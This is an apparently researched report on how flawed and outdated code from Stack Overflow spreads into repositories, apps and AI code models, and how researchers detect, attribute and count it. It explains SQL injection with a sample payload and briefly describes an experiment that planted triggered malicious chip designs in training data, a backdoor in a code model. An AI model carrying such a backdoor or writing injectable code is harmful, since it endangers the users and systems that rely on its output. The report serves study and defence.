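# Insecure and Outdated Code: From Public Forums to AI Model Outputs

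## How a forum answer can end up in a model's output

Code models are AI systems that write computer programs on request. They learn to do this from very large collections of code and writing about code, some of it from websites where programmers answer each other's questions. Some of those answers contain security flaws. Others worked when they were posted but have since stopped working because the software around them changed. Code models make both kinds of mistake, and many researchers suspect that the models learn a good share of them from the forums. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is hard to prove for any particular piece of code.

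### Forums, repositories and code models

Stack Overflow is the dominant programming forum. The company says the site dates from 2008 and that nearly everyone who codes uses it (*Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). A programmer posts a question, other users reply, and readers vote the replies up or down. A typical reply contains a snippet, a short piece of code that shows how to do something. People who write snippets tend to leave out whatever would distract from the point, such as checks on what a user has typed in. When someone pastes the snippet into real software, those parts are missing there too.

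Stack Overflow's archive holds more than 24 million questions, according to the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网 (*Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少*, 2026), but it has almost stopped growing. New questions fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and to 969 in September 2026, according to counts from the forum's public database in Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). (The database omits deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.) Most of what a model can learn about programming from the archive is therefore years old, and few new answers are replacing the old ones.

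Developers keep finished software outside the forums, mainly on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories. A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) reports that GitHub had over 254 million public repositories in April 2025. Most projects rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs call. A library's API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions it offers to those programs.

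A code model is a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Some code models specialise in programming, while others are general chatbots that can also write code. Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text and code, called the training corpus, by adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often to make the model follow instructions. The parameters contain no index of the documents that shaped them, which is the main reason it is hard to trace an output to a source.

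### Insecure code and outdated code

Writers on this subject often run two faults together. One is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. These two lines of Python look up a user in a database:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line builds a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, by inserting the visitor's input into the middle of it. This works for an ordinary name. But if a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. Sending the command and the input separately prevents this, because the database then never treats the input as part of the command. The attack is called SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of security flaw. A CVE number, by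 contrast, identifies one known vulnerability in one product. If somebody found the lines above in a shop's published software and reported them, that vulnerability could receive its own CVE number.

The other fault is age. These two lines add a row to a table with pandas, a popular Python library for handling data:

```python
row = pd.DataFrame({"name": [name]})
users = users.append(row)
```

For years this was a normal way to do it. In 2022 the maintainers of pandas deprecated `append`, meaning they advised against using it and pointed to a replacement. They removed it in version 2.0, released in 2023. The same two lines therefore run without a warning on an old installation, run with one on a slightly newer installation, and crash on a current one, but none of these outcomes helps an attacker.

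Outdated code can also be insecure. Python's `ssl.wrap_socket` function, which opened encrypted connections, did not check that a program had reached the intended server. Partly for that reason, Python's maintainers deprecated it in version 3.7 and removed it in 3.12. The two faults can also occur separately in one short program. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, opens with a registration page of about twenty lines that contains an injectable SQL query and, two lines later, an outdated call to `append`.

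Insecure and outdated code are worth distinguishing because they behave differently over time. Joining strings into a query was a mistake in 2008 and still is, whereas the pandas answer that uses `append` was right when it was posted. Deleting vulnerable code from a training corpus would therefore leave the calls to `append` in place, and giving a model the current pandas manual would address those calls but do little to stop it from joining strings into queries.

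Researchers also detect insecure and outdated code differently. For insecure code, they usually use a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Common ones are Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL. Static analysers find only the patterns that somebody has written rules for. The one in CyberSecEval, a security test for code models, has 189 rules. A manual check cited by He and colleagues found that 96% of its alarms were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure code of the kinds it covers. An analyser also cannot always tell whether a flaw is exploitable. For example, the joined query is harmless if `name` is a constant that the programmer typed. For outdated code, researchers use a list of the functions each library version supports. Whether the code counts as outdated depends on which version the user has installed, which many questions and prompts leave out.

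Neither instrument checks whether the code works, so an empty program would pass both. More careful tests therefore measure the secure-and-correct rate, the share of outputs that work and also lack the flaw being tested for.

### The chain and its shortcut

A flaw in a forum answer can reach a model's output in five steps. Somebody posts an answer with a flawed snippet. A developer copies the snippet into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. A company or research group building a model downloads public repositories, including this one, into its training corpus. The model trains on it. Much later, a user asks for something similar, and the model writes code with the same flaw.

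Any of these steps can fail. The developer may fix the snippet while pasting it. The people who assemble the corpus may remove the file as a duplicate, because of its licence, or through filtering (removing flagged examples before training). The snippet may appear only once among billions of lines and have no noticeable effect on the model, and fine-tuning may later train the model to write better code. But copying can also increase the snippet's presence in the training data. If hundreds of projects have adopted it, each with slightly different variable names, it can appear there hundreds of times, while the forum post alone would have appeared once.

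Model developers also train on forum archives directly, without going through code repositories. Stack Overflow confirmed this in a statement of 29 October 2026, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces, saying that its content "is used to train and improve models". The company sells access to that content through OverflowAPI, and VentureBeat named Google as the product's launch partner. Stack Overflow (2024) announced a similar agreement with OpenAI in May of that year, and OpenAI said it would use the service to improve its models.

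It is less clear how much the archive helps a model. SiliconANGLE (2024) described an internal test by Stack Overflow, which sells the data, in which the company trained a version of Llama 2, an openly available model with 34 billion parameters, on data from OverflowAPI. The share of coding tasks that the model completed rose by nearly 20%. This figure measures whether the code worked, so the model could have learned insecure practices along with useful ones.

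Under the OpenAI agreement, ChatGPT would also show forum material to users directly. This is retrieval, in which a system finds documents at the moment of a request and places them in the model's prompt. A retrieved snippet can appear in the answer even if it wasn't in the model's training data. Code that the user supplies can also shape the answer. A programmer who asks for one more function in a file full of `append` calls may well get another `append` back, because the model continues the style of the code in its prompt. Researchers who want to learn about training data from a model's outputs have to exclude the effects of both retrieved material and user-supplied code.

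### Resemblance, lineage and intervention

Researchers have three kinds of evidence linking a forum answer to a model's output, and some are much stronger than others.

Resemblance means the output looks like the supposed source. It may contain the same flaw, call the same obsolete function or match line by line. Researchers establish resemblance with static analysers or clone detection, an automatic search for copied or near-copied code. Evidence of resemblance is easy to collect and requires no access to the training corpus, so much of what is known about commercial models comes from it.

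Resemblance to a forum answer does not identify the source of a model's code. Joining strings with a plus sign is the first thing a beginner thinks of when a query has to contain a name. A model that has learned SQL syntax and how to join strings in Python can produce the vulnerable query even if it was never trained on a forum post. Obsolete functions provide slightly more evidence of a source. He and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two programs, one representing training data and the other a model's output. The first fetches a weather report and the second a share price, and both use `urllib2`, a module that Python 3 no longer has. The match suggests that the model learned from Python 2 code. But `urllib2` was part of Python 2's standard library, so it appears in manuals, tutorials and repositories as well as on forums, and the match gives no reason to favor one of these sources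 over another.

A long word-for-word match between a model's output and a text does not prove that the exact text was in the model's training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They then gave a model the first 25 tokens of each training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. This is a standard test for memorisation, which means reproducing specific training examples rather than general patterns. They deleted every exact occurrence of the 50-token sequences the model had completed and trained a new model on the remaining data. The new model still completed about 40% of those sequences word for word.

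Some of the deleted passages had survived as near-duplicates that differed by a character or two, and others as shorter overlapping fragments. A few were so regular, like a counting sequence, that a model could work out the rest. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So a long exact match is still decent evidence that something very close to the text was in the training data, but it is poor evidence of which document that was, especially for popular snippets, which exist in many slightly altered copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test on another model and reports that many of the memorised passages were licence notices and other boilerplate shared by thousands of files. The two-line query above is also shorter than the passages in these experiments, so it is easier to produce by chance.

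Attribution is the attempt to identify the training examples responsible for a model's output. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, argues that current language models cannot link what they generate back to the original data. It also argues that methods such as searching the web for a match afterward supply a plausible source for an output without tracing the real one.

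Lineage, a documented path of copies, is stronger evidence than resemblance. The path might include a dated forum post, a later commit containing the same code, perhaps a comment linking to the post, and a published corpus that includes the repository. Documenting it depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of code came from and how it changed. Dates can let a researcher rule out that the forum user copied the code from the project, which resemblance alone leaves open. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi assembled an unusually long history for a vulnerable file-server snippet that first appeared around 2010. But researchers can trace lineage only as far as the corpus. It can show that a model had the opportunity to learn from a snippet, but not whether the model would have written the same code anyway.

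Only an intervention can show whether particular training data caused a model's output. A researcher trains two models that are alike except for one deliberate difference in the data, gives them the same prompts and compares the results. If the outputs differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in data caused it. Some of these experiments filter insecure code out of a corpus, and others add bad code. In one described by He and colleagues, researchers planted malicious chip designs in the training data, each tied to a trigger, and the trained model reproduced the malicious part whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. This is good evidence that a model can learn a specific flaw from specific examples. It is weaker evidence about ordinary forum mistakes, because nobody has arranged them for maximum effect and the corpus also contains plenty of correct code that can counteract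 them.

Interventions on training data tend to test whole categories of code. They can show that removing thousands of vulnerable files changes how often a model writes vulnerable code, but they seldom measure the effect of a single forum user's answer. They are also expensive because they require retraining the model, which for a large model costs far more than most research groups can pay.

The published evidence includes all of these grades. In their review, He and colleagues found ten papers that connect vulnerable training examples with vulnerable output and fourteen that connect incorrect or obsolete examples with incorrect output. Some of these are controlled experiments, while others audit a corpus or examine outputs. In some, the link to training data is only the researchers' explanation of what they saw. He and colleagues therefore describe the link as an association unless a study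 isolated a cause. For commercial models with undisclosed training data, outsiders usually have to rely on resemblance, because they can't inspect the corpus or retrain the model without part of it.

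## Insecure and outdated answers on programming forums

Most flawed answers do what the person asking wanted. Someone asks how to read a file or encrypt a password, and the answerer posts the few lines that do it, leaving out checks for unusual input because they would make the example longer and harder to follow. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) note in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* that security is usually not an answerer's first priority. In their study, reviewers who had passed a graduate course in secure coding examined C++ snippets and initially identified 498 as possibly vulnerable. The reviewers then read the question behind each one to check what values the code would receive, because a few lines out of context are often not enough to tell whether the code is flawed.

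Stack Overflow's ratings don't reliably expose these flaws. Users vote on answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. But a query vulnerable to injection still runs, so a voter has to know about the attack to mark it down. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) compared the community's ratings of secure and insecure advice. They concluded that readers can't rely on the community to tell the two apart, according to Help Net Security's *Popular coding advice doesn’t necessarily equal secure coding advice*. Rahman and colleagues found that users with high reputation scores, which come mainly from votes and accepted answers, were as likely as anyone else to post insecure Python.

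Some answers also start from someone else's code. For *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues surveyed 201 high-reputation users, 200 of whom post code. Of these, 106 very often write it from scratch, but 66 very often adapt the code in the question, which can carry the asker's mistakes into the answer. Copying from open-source projects is less common, though 54 do it at least occasionally.

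Once a flawed answer is posted, nobody is responsible for maintaining it. Readers usually see the accepted answer first, directly below the question. Someone who spots a problem can leave a comment, but *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* notes that comments earn no reputation and are easy to miss. In its example, a comment describing a flaw in an accepted answer had a score of 1,135, while the answer had 376.

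### C and C++ answers, measured twice

In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted flawed answers in C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves. Their dataset preserves every version of every snippet up to December 2018. They discarded snippets under five lines, used a program called Guesslang to remove other languages, and checked each remaining version with Cppcheck, a static analyser. Many of Cppcheck's warnings concern memory that a program never releases or files that it never closes, which are real defects but not always exploitable.

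The alarms were fairly reliable. Selvaraj and Uddin (2022), in *Does Collaborative Editing Help Mitigate Security Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Shared IoT Code Examples?*, report that Zhang and colleagues judged 85 of 100 alarms accurate. They had already excluded 129,395 of the initial 154,198 alarms as syntax errors, which are normal in code fragments and would be caught by a code editor.

Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated the study on data up to June 2022.

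| | Zhang and colleagues, data to 2018 | Jallow and Bugiel, data to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets of five lines or more | 724,784 | 938,643 |
| Flagged snippets | 11,748 (1.6%) | 30,254 (3.2%) |
| Flagged snippets already flawed in their first version | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Flagged snippets never revised | 69% | 80.6% |
| Revised flagged snippets that ended with fewer weaknesses | 33.4% | 3.8% |
| Revised flagged snippets that ended with more weaknesses | 14.8% | 2.3% |
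| Users posting C or C++ who posted flagged code | 7.5% | 17.0% |

The flagged share has apparently doubled. Jallow and Bugiel conclude that the forum now contains proportionally more vulnerable snippets, but their appendix suggests the opposite.

The two columns differ in method as well as date. Zhang and colleagues' program and their version of Guesslang were both unavailable, and the current version of Guesslang misclassified 4,901 of their 11,235 flagged answers as Java. Jallow and Bugiel therefore dropped Guesslang and relied on Cppcheck to reject code it couldn't parse as C or C++. They didn't know which version of Cppcheck the original study had used, so they tried 15 and chose 1.86 as the closest match. For the main comparison, though, they used the newer version 2.13, reasoning that anyone running the study four years later would have done the same.

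The appendix gives results for both versions of Cppcheck on both datasets, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the method, the Cppcheck version and the data. On the original 2018 data, the rebuilt method with version 1.86 flags 16,533 snippets instead of 11,748. Switching to version 2.13 on the same data raises the count to 24,699, and moving to the 2022 data raises it to 30,254. Changes on the forum therefore account for only 5,555 of the 18,506 additional flagged snippets, or 30%.

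Even that increase was slower than the forum's growth. With the analyser held constant, the number of flagged C and C++ snippets rose by 22% to 24% from 2018, while the number of all snippets of five lines or more rose by 29.5%. Under version 2.13, the flagged share fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

The apparent drop in repairs is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found 1,218 flagged snippets that had improved through revision by 2018, while Jallow and Bugiel found 221 in a history that runs to 2022. The dataset keeps old versions, so about a thousand improvements can't have disappeared unless users deleted the posts or undid the fixes on a large scale. The two set-ups more likely flagged different weaknesses. For instance, reliance on undefined behavior (code whose result the language's rules don't specify) rose from the sixth most common weakness to the second. The rise in snippets never revised,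 from 69% to 80.6%, has the same problem, because Jallow and Bugiel don't break it down by analyser version.

In both columns, more than nine in ten flagged snippets were flawed from the start, so edits seldom introduced the problem. Most of these snippets had never been revised, but when one was, the number of weaknesses fell more often than it rose.

### Python, JavaScript and Java

Jallow and Bugiel replicated five other studies, including one of a detection tool called DICOS, described below. Two more concern Python and JavaScript.

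Rahman and colleagues collected questions that Python projects on GitHub link to, then searched the answers for calls that programmers commonly use in insecure ways. This replication is more reliable than the C and C++ one because Jallow and Bugiel first reproduced the original numbers on the original data. In the newer data, 4.9% of questions had at least one insecure answer, down from 18.1%, and 2.2% of accepted answers had an insecure snippet, down from 9.8%.

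The snippet counts are hard to reconcile with the drop to 4.9%. Snippets open to code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's commands, rose from 2,319 to 5,734, even though the total number of snippets examined fell from 529,054 to 239,575. Jallow and Bugiel don't explain why Python answers look much safer when counted by question but considerably worse when counted by snippet, so the drop is weak evidence that the forum has improved.

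The JavaScript study provides little evidence about security. Campos and colleagues ran ESLint, a program that checks code against a list of rules, on snippets from accepted answers. They found 5.6 million violations, 82.9% of which were matters of style, such as missing semicolons. The replication found 7.4 million violations, and the number in the category for possible errors rose from 6,303 to 8,762.

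The two remaining studies, both by Fischer and colleagues, concern cryptography in Java, including Android apps. They had trained a classifier to label snippets secure or insecure. Neither the classifier nor its training data was available, so Jallow and Bugiel, in the extended version of their paper, tracked later edits to the labelled snippets and judged those edits by hand.

Jallow and Bugiel could trace 2,370 snippets from the 2016 data. By September 2023, nine had changed label, all from insecure to secure, so users had repaired about 1.3% of the 687 that were originally insecure. In a larger set of 16,343 snippets from 2018, 3,992 of the 6,049 answer snippets were insecure, and eight labels changed over the following five years. Jallow and Bugiel correctly count these findings as stable, but they are stable because users fixed almost none of the insecure snippets. Jallow and Bugiel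 suspect that few users know enough cryptography to notice the mistakes or correct them.

The researchers couldn't classify newer snippets, so the current share of insecure snippets is unknown. They counted 24,767 new answers with cryptography-related tags since the 2016 data, an increase of 87.6%. Unless all the newer answers are secure, the number of insecure ones has grown.

### Whether the community corrects itself

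Jallow and Bugiel also looked for corrections across the whole forum. They ran a keyword-based classifier over 49 million comments and the short messages that users can attach to their edits. The classifier marked about 4 million comments, on roughly 3.1 million posts, as security-related. Only about 98,000 of those posts (3.1%) had also received an edit with a security-related message.

The share of correctly reported flaws that somebody fixed could be well above that 3.1%, but it can't be calculated from these data. Of 13.7 million edits, 9.4 million have no message, and some of those must fix security problems. If edits without messages addressed security as often as those with messages, the figure would roughly triple, which would still leave about nine in ten of the posts without a security edit. The comments are also an uncertain guide to flaws, because Jallow and Bugiel warn that the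 classifier may produce many false alarms, and a comment that mentions passwords doesn't necessarily criticize the code.

Commenting and editing seem to be largely separate activities. About 515,000 answers have had at least one edit described as security-related, and at most 98,000 of them, fewer than a fifth, also drew a security comment. So most of the labelled fixes came from people who saw the problem and changed the code without any security comment on the post. The proportion of comments that concern security has risen steadily over the years, while the proportion among edits with messages has stayed at around 13%.

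Many problems are never reported in the comments. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also surveyed 87 people who reuse code from the site, recruited mostly through Facebook and a Thai technology site. Fifty-seven had run into trouble with a snippet, and 36 of those had never reported it. The sample isn't representative of programmers, but the results suggest that a lack of complaints under an answer is poor evidence that the code works.

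### Code that has gone out of date

To measure outdated code, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues looked for snippets that answerers had copied from open-source projects, because a project's later history shows what changed. They took 72,365 Java snippets of at least ten lines from accepted answers in a January 2016 copy of the forum. They compared these with 111 Java projects using two clone detection tools and inspected all 2,289 possible matches. A large majority were standard code that any Java programmer might write. In 153 cases, they found strong evidence that the answerer had copied from a particular project, often a statement in the answer itself.

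Of those 153 snippets, 100 no longer matched the project's current code. The project code was about two years old, on average, when it appeared on the forum, and some of it was already outdated. In November 2011, for example, one answerer posted part of a file from JasperReports, a tool for producing reports, about six months after the project had deleted that file. Other snippets became outdated after they were posted. An answerer posted a function from the data-processing system Hadoop in April 2009. Hadoop's developers rewrote it in February 2013 to fix a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, but the answer still had the old version in October 2017.

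The two-thirds figure applies only to the 153 snippets, not to forum code in general. These snippets are about 0.2% of those examined, and all came from established Java projects. "Outdated" means only that the original has since changed. In 64 of the 100 outdated cases, the developers had added or updated a feature, which may not matter to someone who copied the old code. Fifteen involved deprecated code, and ten contained bugs that the project had fixed. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues judged most of the outdated snippets harmless.

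In May 2018, more than two years after the forum copy was made, the researchers returned to the 100 outdated answers. Ninety-nine were still accepted. Newer answers had appeared under 34 of the questions, but only five questions had an answer with more votes than the outdated one. Six of the outdated answers had a comment warning of a problem, but none of the six had been fixed. One of those comments gave the exact missing line and the number of Hadoop's bug report.

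Answerers describe themselves as more diligent than this. In the survey, 131 said that someone had told them about outdated code in their answers, though usually in only a small share of those answers. Of the 131, 75 said they fixed it in most cases, while 26 rarely or never did. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto (2017), in *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code*, quote one respondent who complained that "old answers have high Google rank", so people try them first and fail. Another, who works with Microsoft's .NET, objected that a method deprecated in one version may be the only way to solve the problem in an older one. Deleting every outdated answer would therefore hurt people who maintain older software. Labelling answers with the versions they apply to would serve them better.

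### Warnings, flags and automatic detection

Users of Stack Overflow have debated adding a "security" or "caution" flag to posts with vulnerable or outdated code, and Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues recommend a flag for outdated answers. Jallow and Bugiel describe the security flag as still a proposal, so its effect could not be measured. Some users see the site as a place to learn and hold readers responsible for understanding code before using it. Stack Overflow (2019) made a similar point on its blog, writing that copying isn't always bad and that problems arise when developers use examples without trying to understand them.

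Jallow and Bugiel considered posting a warning under each of the thousands of flawed snippets they found, but decided against it. Their reasons were good, although the decision left the snippets as they were. An analyser's alarm comes without a proper explanation or a fix, so the comments would have been of little use to readers. Some warnings would have been absurd, since people sometimes post vulnerable code on purpose to ask how the vulnerability works. Automated comments on this scale would also have broken the site's rules.

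Automatic detection would need to be accurate enough to avoid that noise. Hong, Woo and Lee (2021) built DICOS, a tool that uses the community's own corrections to find insecure posts. It compares the first and latest versions of a post and looks for changes in calls to security-sensitive functions, in the order in which the code runs, and in security-related words in the surrounding discussion. If it finds at least two of these kinds of change, it classes the post as insecure. The motivating example in their conference slides is an answer from September 2008, with a timeline running to 2018, that was revised after comments exposed a security problem.

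Hong and colleagues applied DICOS to 668,520 posts and found 12,458 insecure ones. They reported that 91% of the flagged posts they checked were insecure (precision) and that the tool caught 93% of insecure posts (recall). When Jallow and Bugiel ran the published program on 2022 data, recall was 87% but precision was only 11%, so about nine in ten warnings would be false.

Jallow and Bugiel attribute the drop to changes in the forum's content, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same program flagged 26,550 posts in the old data, more than twice the published number. They had to fix several bugs to run the program, and found that parts of the method were only partly implemented. The 11% probably describes the publicly available software fairly, but it doesn't show that the original method stopped working within two years.

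DICOS has a more basic limitation that better software wouldn't remove. It compares versions of a post, so it can't find a flawed answer that nobody has revised. Hong and colleagues had to exclude every post with only one version, about two-thirds of those they had collected. In both C and C++ studies, most flagged snippets had never been revised.

Other researchers have tried to protect the reader instead. Fischer and colleagues built a browser plugin that warns Stack Overflow users about insecure snippets, and Schmidt and colleagues built an extension meant to stop people from copying vulnerable code out of forum posts. Such tools can help the people who install them, but they don't change the answers. A company that trains a model on the forum's archive still gets the original code, without the warning.

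## How copied snippets spread through repositories

When a developer copies a flawed answer into a project, correcting the answer on the forum does not fix the copy. Forum users cannot edit the project's code, and the developer is unlikely to hear about the correction. Researchers have tried to count such copies in phone apps and public repositories. Their totals range from a few hundred confirmed files to nearly 200,000 apps, partly because the researchers accept very different evidence of copying.

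### Finding the copies

The simplest evidence that code was copied from Stack Overflow is a link to the post. The site's licence requires people who reuse code to credit the post, and some developers paste its address into a comment beside the code, where researchers can search for it. Many others don't include a link. In a survey of 122 Stack Overflow users by Baltes and colleagues, cited in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, about half said they had copied code without credit. A link also doesn't prove that the developer copied the code, since people cite posts for their explanations too. Even when the code was copied, the link leads to the post as a whole, which may have had several versions, only some of them flawed.

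Clone detection compares the code itself, so it can find copies without links. It works less well on short snippets and on code that the developer has changed. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) tested a clone detector called NiCad on Java files that link to forum answers. Among snippets of at least ten lines, NiCad found 60% of the expected copies, and 98% of its matches were correct. When the researchers lowered the minimum to five lines, it found only 24%. Some of the misses may be files that cite an answer without containing its code. A two-line vulnerable query would be too short for either setting. Loosening the definition of a match can produce many false matches. When the researchers checked 30 Java matches with a similarity score of 70%, 21 were false.

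Neither links nor clone detection reliably shows who copied from whom. Forum users also take code from projects, as the outdated Hadoop and JasperReports snippets show, so researchers have to check which copy is older. Jallow and colleagues had 102,236 passages of project code that matched snippets on Stack Overflow. For 17,694 of those passages (17%), every matching snippet was posted later than the project code, so none of them could have been the source. A study without dates would have counted all of these passages as copies from Stack Overflow. Even with dates, the forum user and the developer may both have copied from the same tutorial.

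### Android apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) made the largest count in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searching 1,305,820 free Android apps for security-related snippets from the forum. They labelled 1,360 snippets from answers by hand to train a classifier. The classifier then marked 1,161 of the full set of 3,834 snippets, from both questions and answers, as insecure.

The researchers had the apps only in compiled form, so they couldn't compare source code. They converted snippets and apps into graphs that show how data passes between instructions. A match required the graphs to be at least 91% similar and the app to contain the snippet's constants and the names of its security functions. By this test, 15.4% of the apps contained a security-related snippet from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

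Most of that result comes from a single snippet, an empty TrustManager, which matched 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together matched 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total. An app uses a TrustManager to check a server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. If the checking functions are empty, the app accepts any certificate, and an attacker who controls the network can pose as the server and read private data.

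The evidence of copying is weakest for this snippet. Empty functions contain no code to compare as graphs, so Fischer and colleagues identified them by their names, which Java requires. Any developer who turned off the check in the shortest possible way would have produced a match without visiting the forum. Some matches may also come from libraries that many apps include.

A second reason for doubt is that 198,347 of the matching apps matched a snippet from a question, and only 40,786 matched one from an answer. People who ask questions often post code they are already using, so some of it may have been copied from an app to the forum. Dates might have shown which came first, but the matching rules didn't use them.

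Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully prove where the code came from, but they think Stack Overflow is the likely source because developers rely on it heavily and because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. However, a common programming problem would lead to more views and more similar code even if nobody copied anything. I therefore read the 15.4% as the share of apps with code that also appears on Stack Overflow. Apps with an empty TrustManager are vulnerable regardless of where the code came from.

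### Links to C++ answers

Verdi and colleagues reviewed C++ snippets from answers that GitHub files link to. The final version of their paper reports 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers and, according to its abstract, 2,859 GitHub projects reused the vulnerable code. The preprint gave the number of vulnerable snippets as 69, which Jallow and colleagues still cite.

The body of the paper supports a much smaller claim. It gives 2,859 as the number of links from GitHub files to the 69 answers. The researchers searched for distinctive strings from the vulnerable code and found 287 files that seemed to contain it. They inspected these files and found that 34 had a corrected version and 253 were still vulnerable.

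Links predict copying much better for some answers than for others. Answers with a flaw that can cause an endless loop had 1,539 links, but the researchers confirmed only four copies. For a flaw in handling special characters, they confirmed 141 copies from 151 links.

The string search probably missed some copies, but it's hard to tell how many. Verdi and colleagues tested it on 296 files alongside a simpler search that used random keywords. The string search results imply that 252 of those files were vulnerable, while the simpler search results imply 76, so at least one figure must be wrong. The study's most reliable figure is its count of 253 vulnerable files, which is less than a tenth of the number in the abstract.

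### When somebody fixes the original

Suppose a forum user posts a twelve-line Python login function with an SQL query vulnerable to injection, and ten projects copy it. Five paste it unchanged, three rename some variables, and two keep only the lines with the query. Three of the unchanged copies include a link to the post. A search for links would find those three, a clone detector that requires exact matches would find five, and a more tolerant one might find eight.

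Two years later, a commenter points out the flaw and the answerer fixes it. One project's maintainer happens to see the edit and makes the same change, but the other nine projects stay vulnerable. Anyone who collects all the public versions after that, for example to train a model, gets nine flawed ones and two safe ones, even though the forum answer is now correct.

The nine remaining flaws are orphan vulnerabilities. *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) uses this term for flaws that remain in copied code after somebody has fixed them in another project. Flaws also remain in copied code when the fix is on a forum. An orphan vulnerability can be more dangerous than an undiscovered one, because attackers can learn from the fix what to look for.

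Jallow and colleagues looked for real cases of this kind. They took 1.5 million snippets in Java, JavaScript, Python and C, each at least ten lines long and edited at least once by the end of 2020. They compared all 3.5 million versions of these snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects, excluding retired projects, teaching material and forks (copies of whole projects). The comparison took about 17 weeks on four large servers.

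Many passages matched several forum posts, so the researchers chose the most likely source. After removing posts that were too recent, they preferred closer matches, answers over questions, and posts with more votes. When tested on 315 passages in files that link to an answer, these rules picked the linked post 304 times. This suggests that the rules choose well between posts, but it is little evidence of whether code without a link came from the forum at all, because the test used only files whose developers had cited it.

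The search found likely copies in 2,824 projects, about a quarter of the total. Of the 4,755 snippet versions in those projects, 2,405 (51%) were outdated, meaning the forum had a newer version. At least one outdated snippet appeared in 2,109 projects. The researchers found no project that had updated a snippet to a newer forum version. The 51% can't be applied to forum snippets in general because the study excluded those that nobody had edited.

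Most of the edits had nothing to do with security. Jallow and colleagues searched by keyword, then read the posts, and found 26 with fixes that 43 projects had missed. Not all of these were security fixes. Jallow and colleagues write that 38 of the projects had a flaw with security implications, but their list of projects gives a CWE number for only 27 and describes the problems in the other 16 as ordinary bugs.

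One of the security cases is an answer about formatting XML, a common file format for structured data. The February 2011 version let an attacker read confidential data with a specially written XML file. Apache Lucene-Solr, a popular search project, added that version in January 2012. A commenter reported the flaw almost ten years after the version was posted, and the answer was fixed in March 2021. Lucene-Solr still contained the vulnerable version when the researchers examined the project.

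The 43 projects are a small share of those studied, but the method, like DICOS, can't find a flaw in an answer that nobody has revised.

Jallow and colleagues sent 51 notices about problems in copied code to the 43 projects. Thirty-three projects provided a fix, three replied that they were no longer maintained, and seven didn't answer. Verdi and colleagues had much less success. Their 174 reports brought 15 replies, and only two people said they had fixed the flaw. Eight kept the code because they didn't expect attackers to be able to reach it. The difference may be partly because the projects in the study by Jallow and colleagues were popular and mostly active. Those researchers also wrote directly to many maintainers, while Verdi and colleagues posted their reports with a script.

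### Copies of whole files

Researchers can search for orphan vulnerabilities on a much larger scale if they look for whole files instead of snippets. Git, the system most projects use to record changes, computes a hash for every version of a file. The hash is a short code that depends only on the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash in every repository. Researchers can find copies of a vulnerable file by looking up its hash in World of Code, a collection of nearly all public code, without comparing the files themselves. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so the lookup misses altered copies. Searching for every past version of the original file recovers some of them, but would still miss a snippet pasted into a developer's own file.

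Reid and colleagues used this method to follow four known vulnerabilities in widely copied libraries and found thousands of projects with vulnerable copies. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning developers about vulnerable libraries, reported none of them. Such tools read the list of libraries that a project declares, and a copied file isn't on it. The researchers also offered patches to some maintainers, but few accepted them.

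Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) then extended the search to 3,615 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. They found more than three million vulnerable copies in over 700,000 projects, after excluding ordinary forks. Projects had fixed only 1.3% of the copies, and those fixes took 469 days on average.

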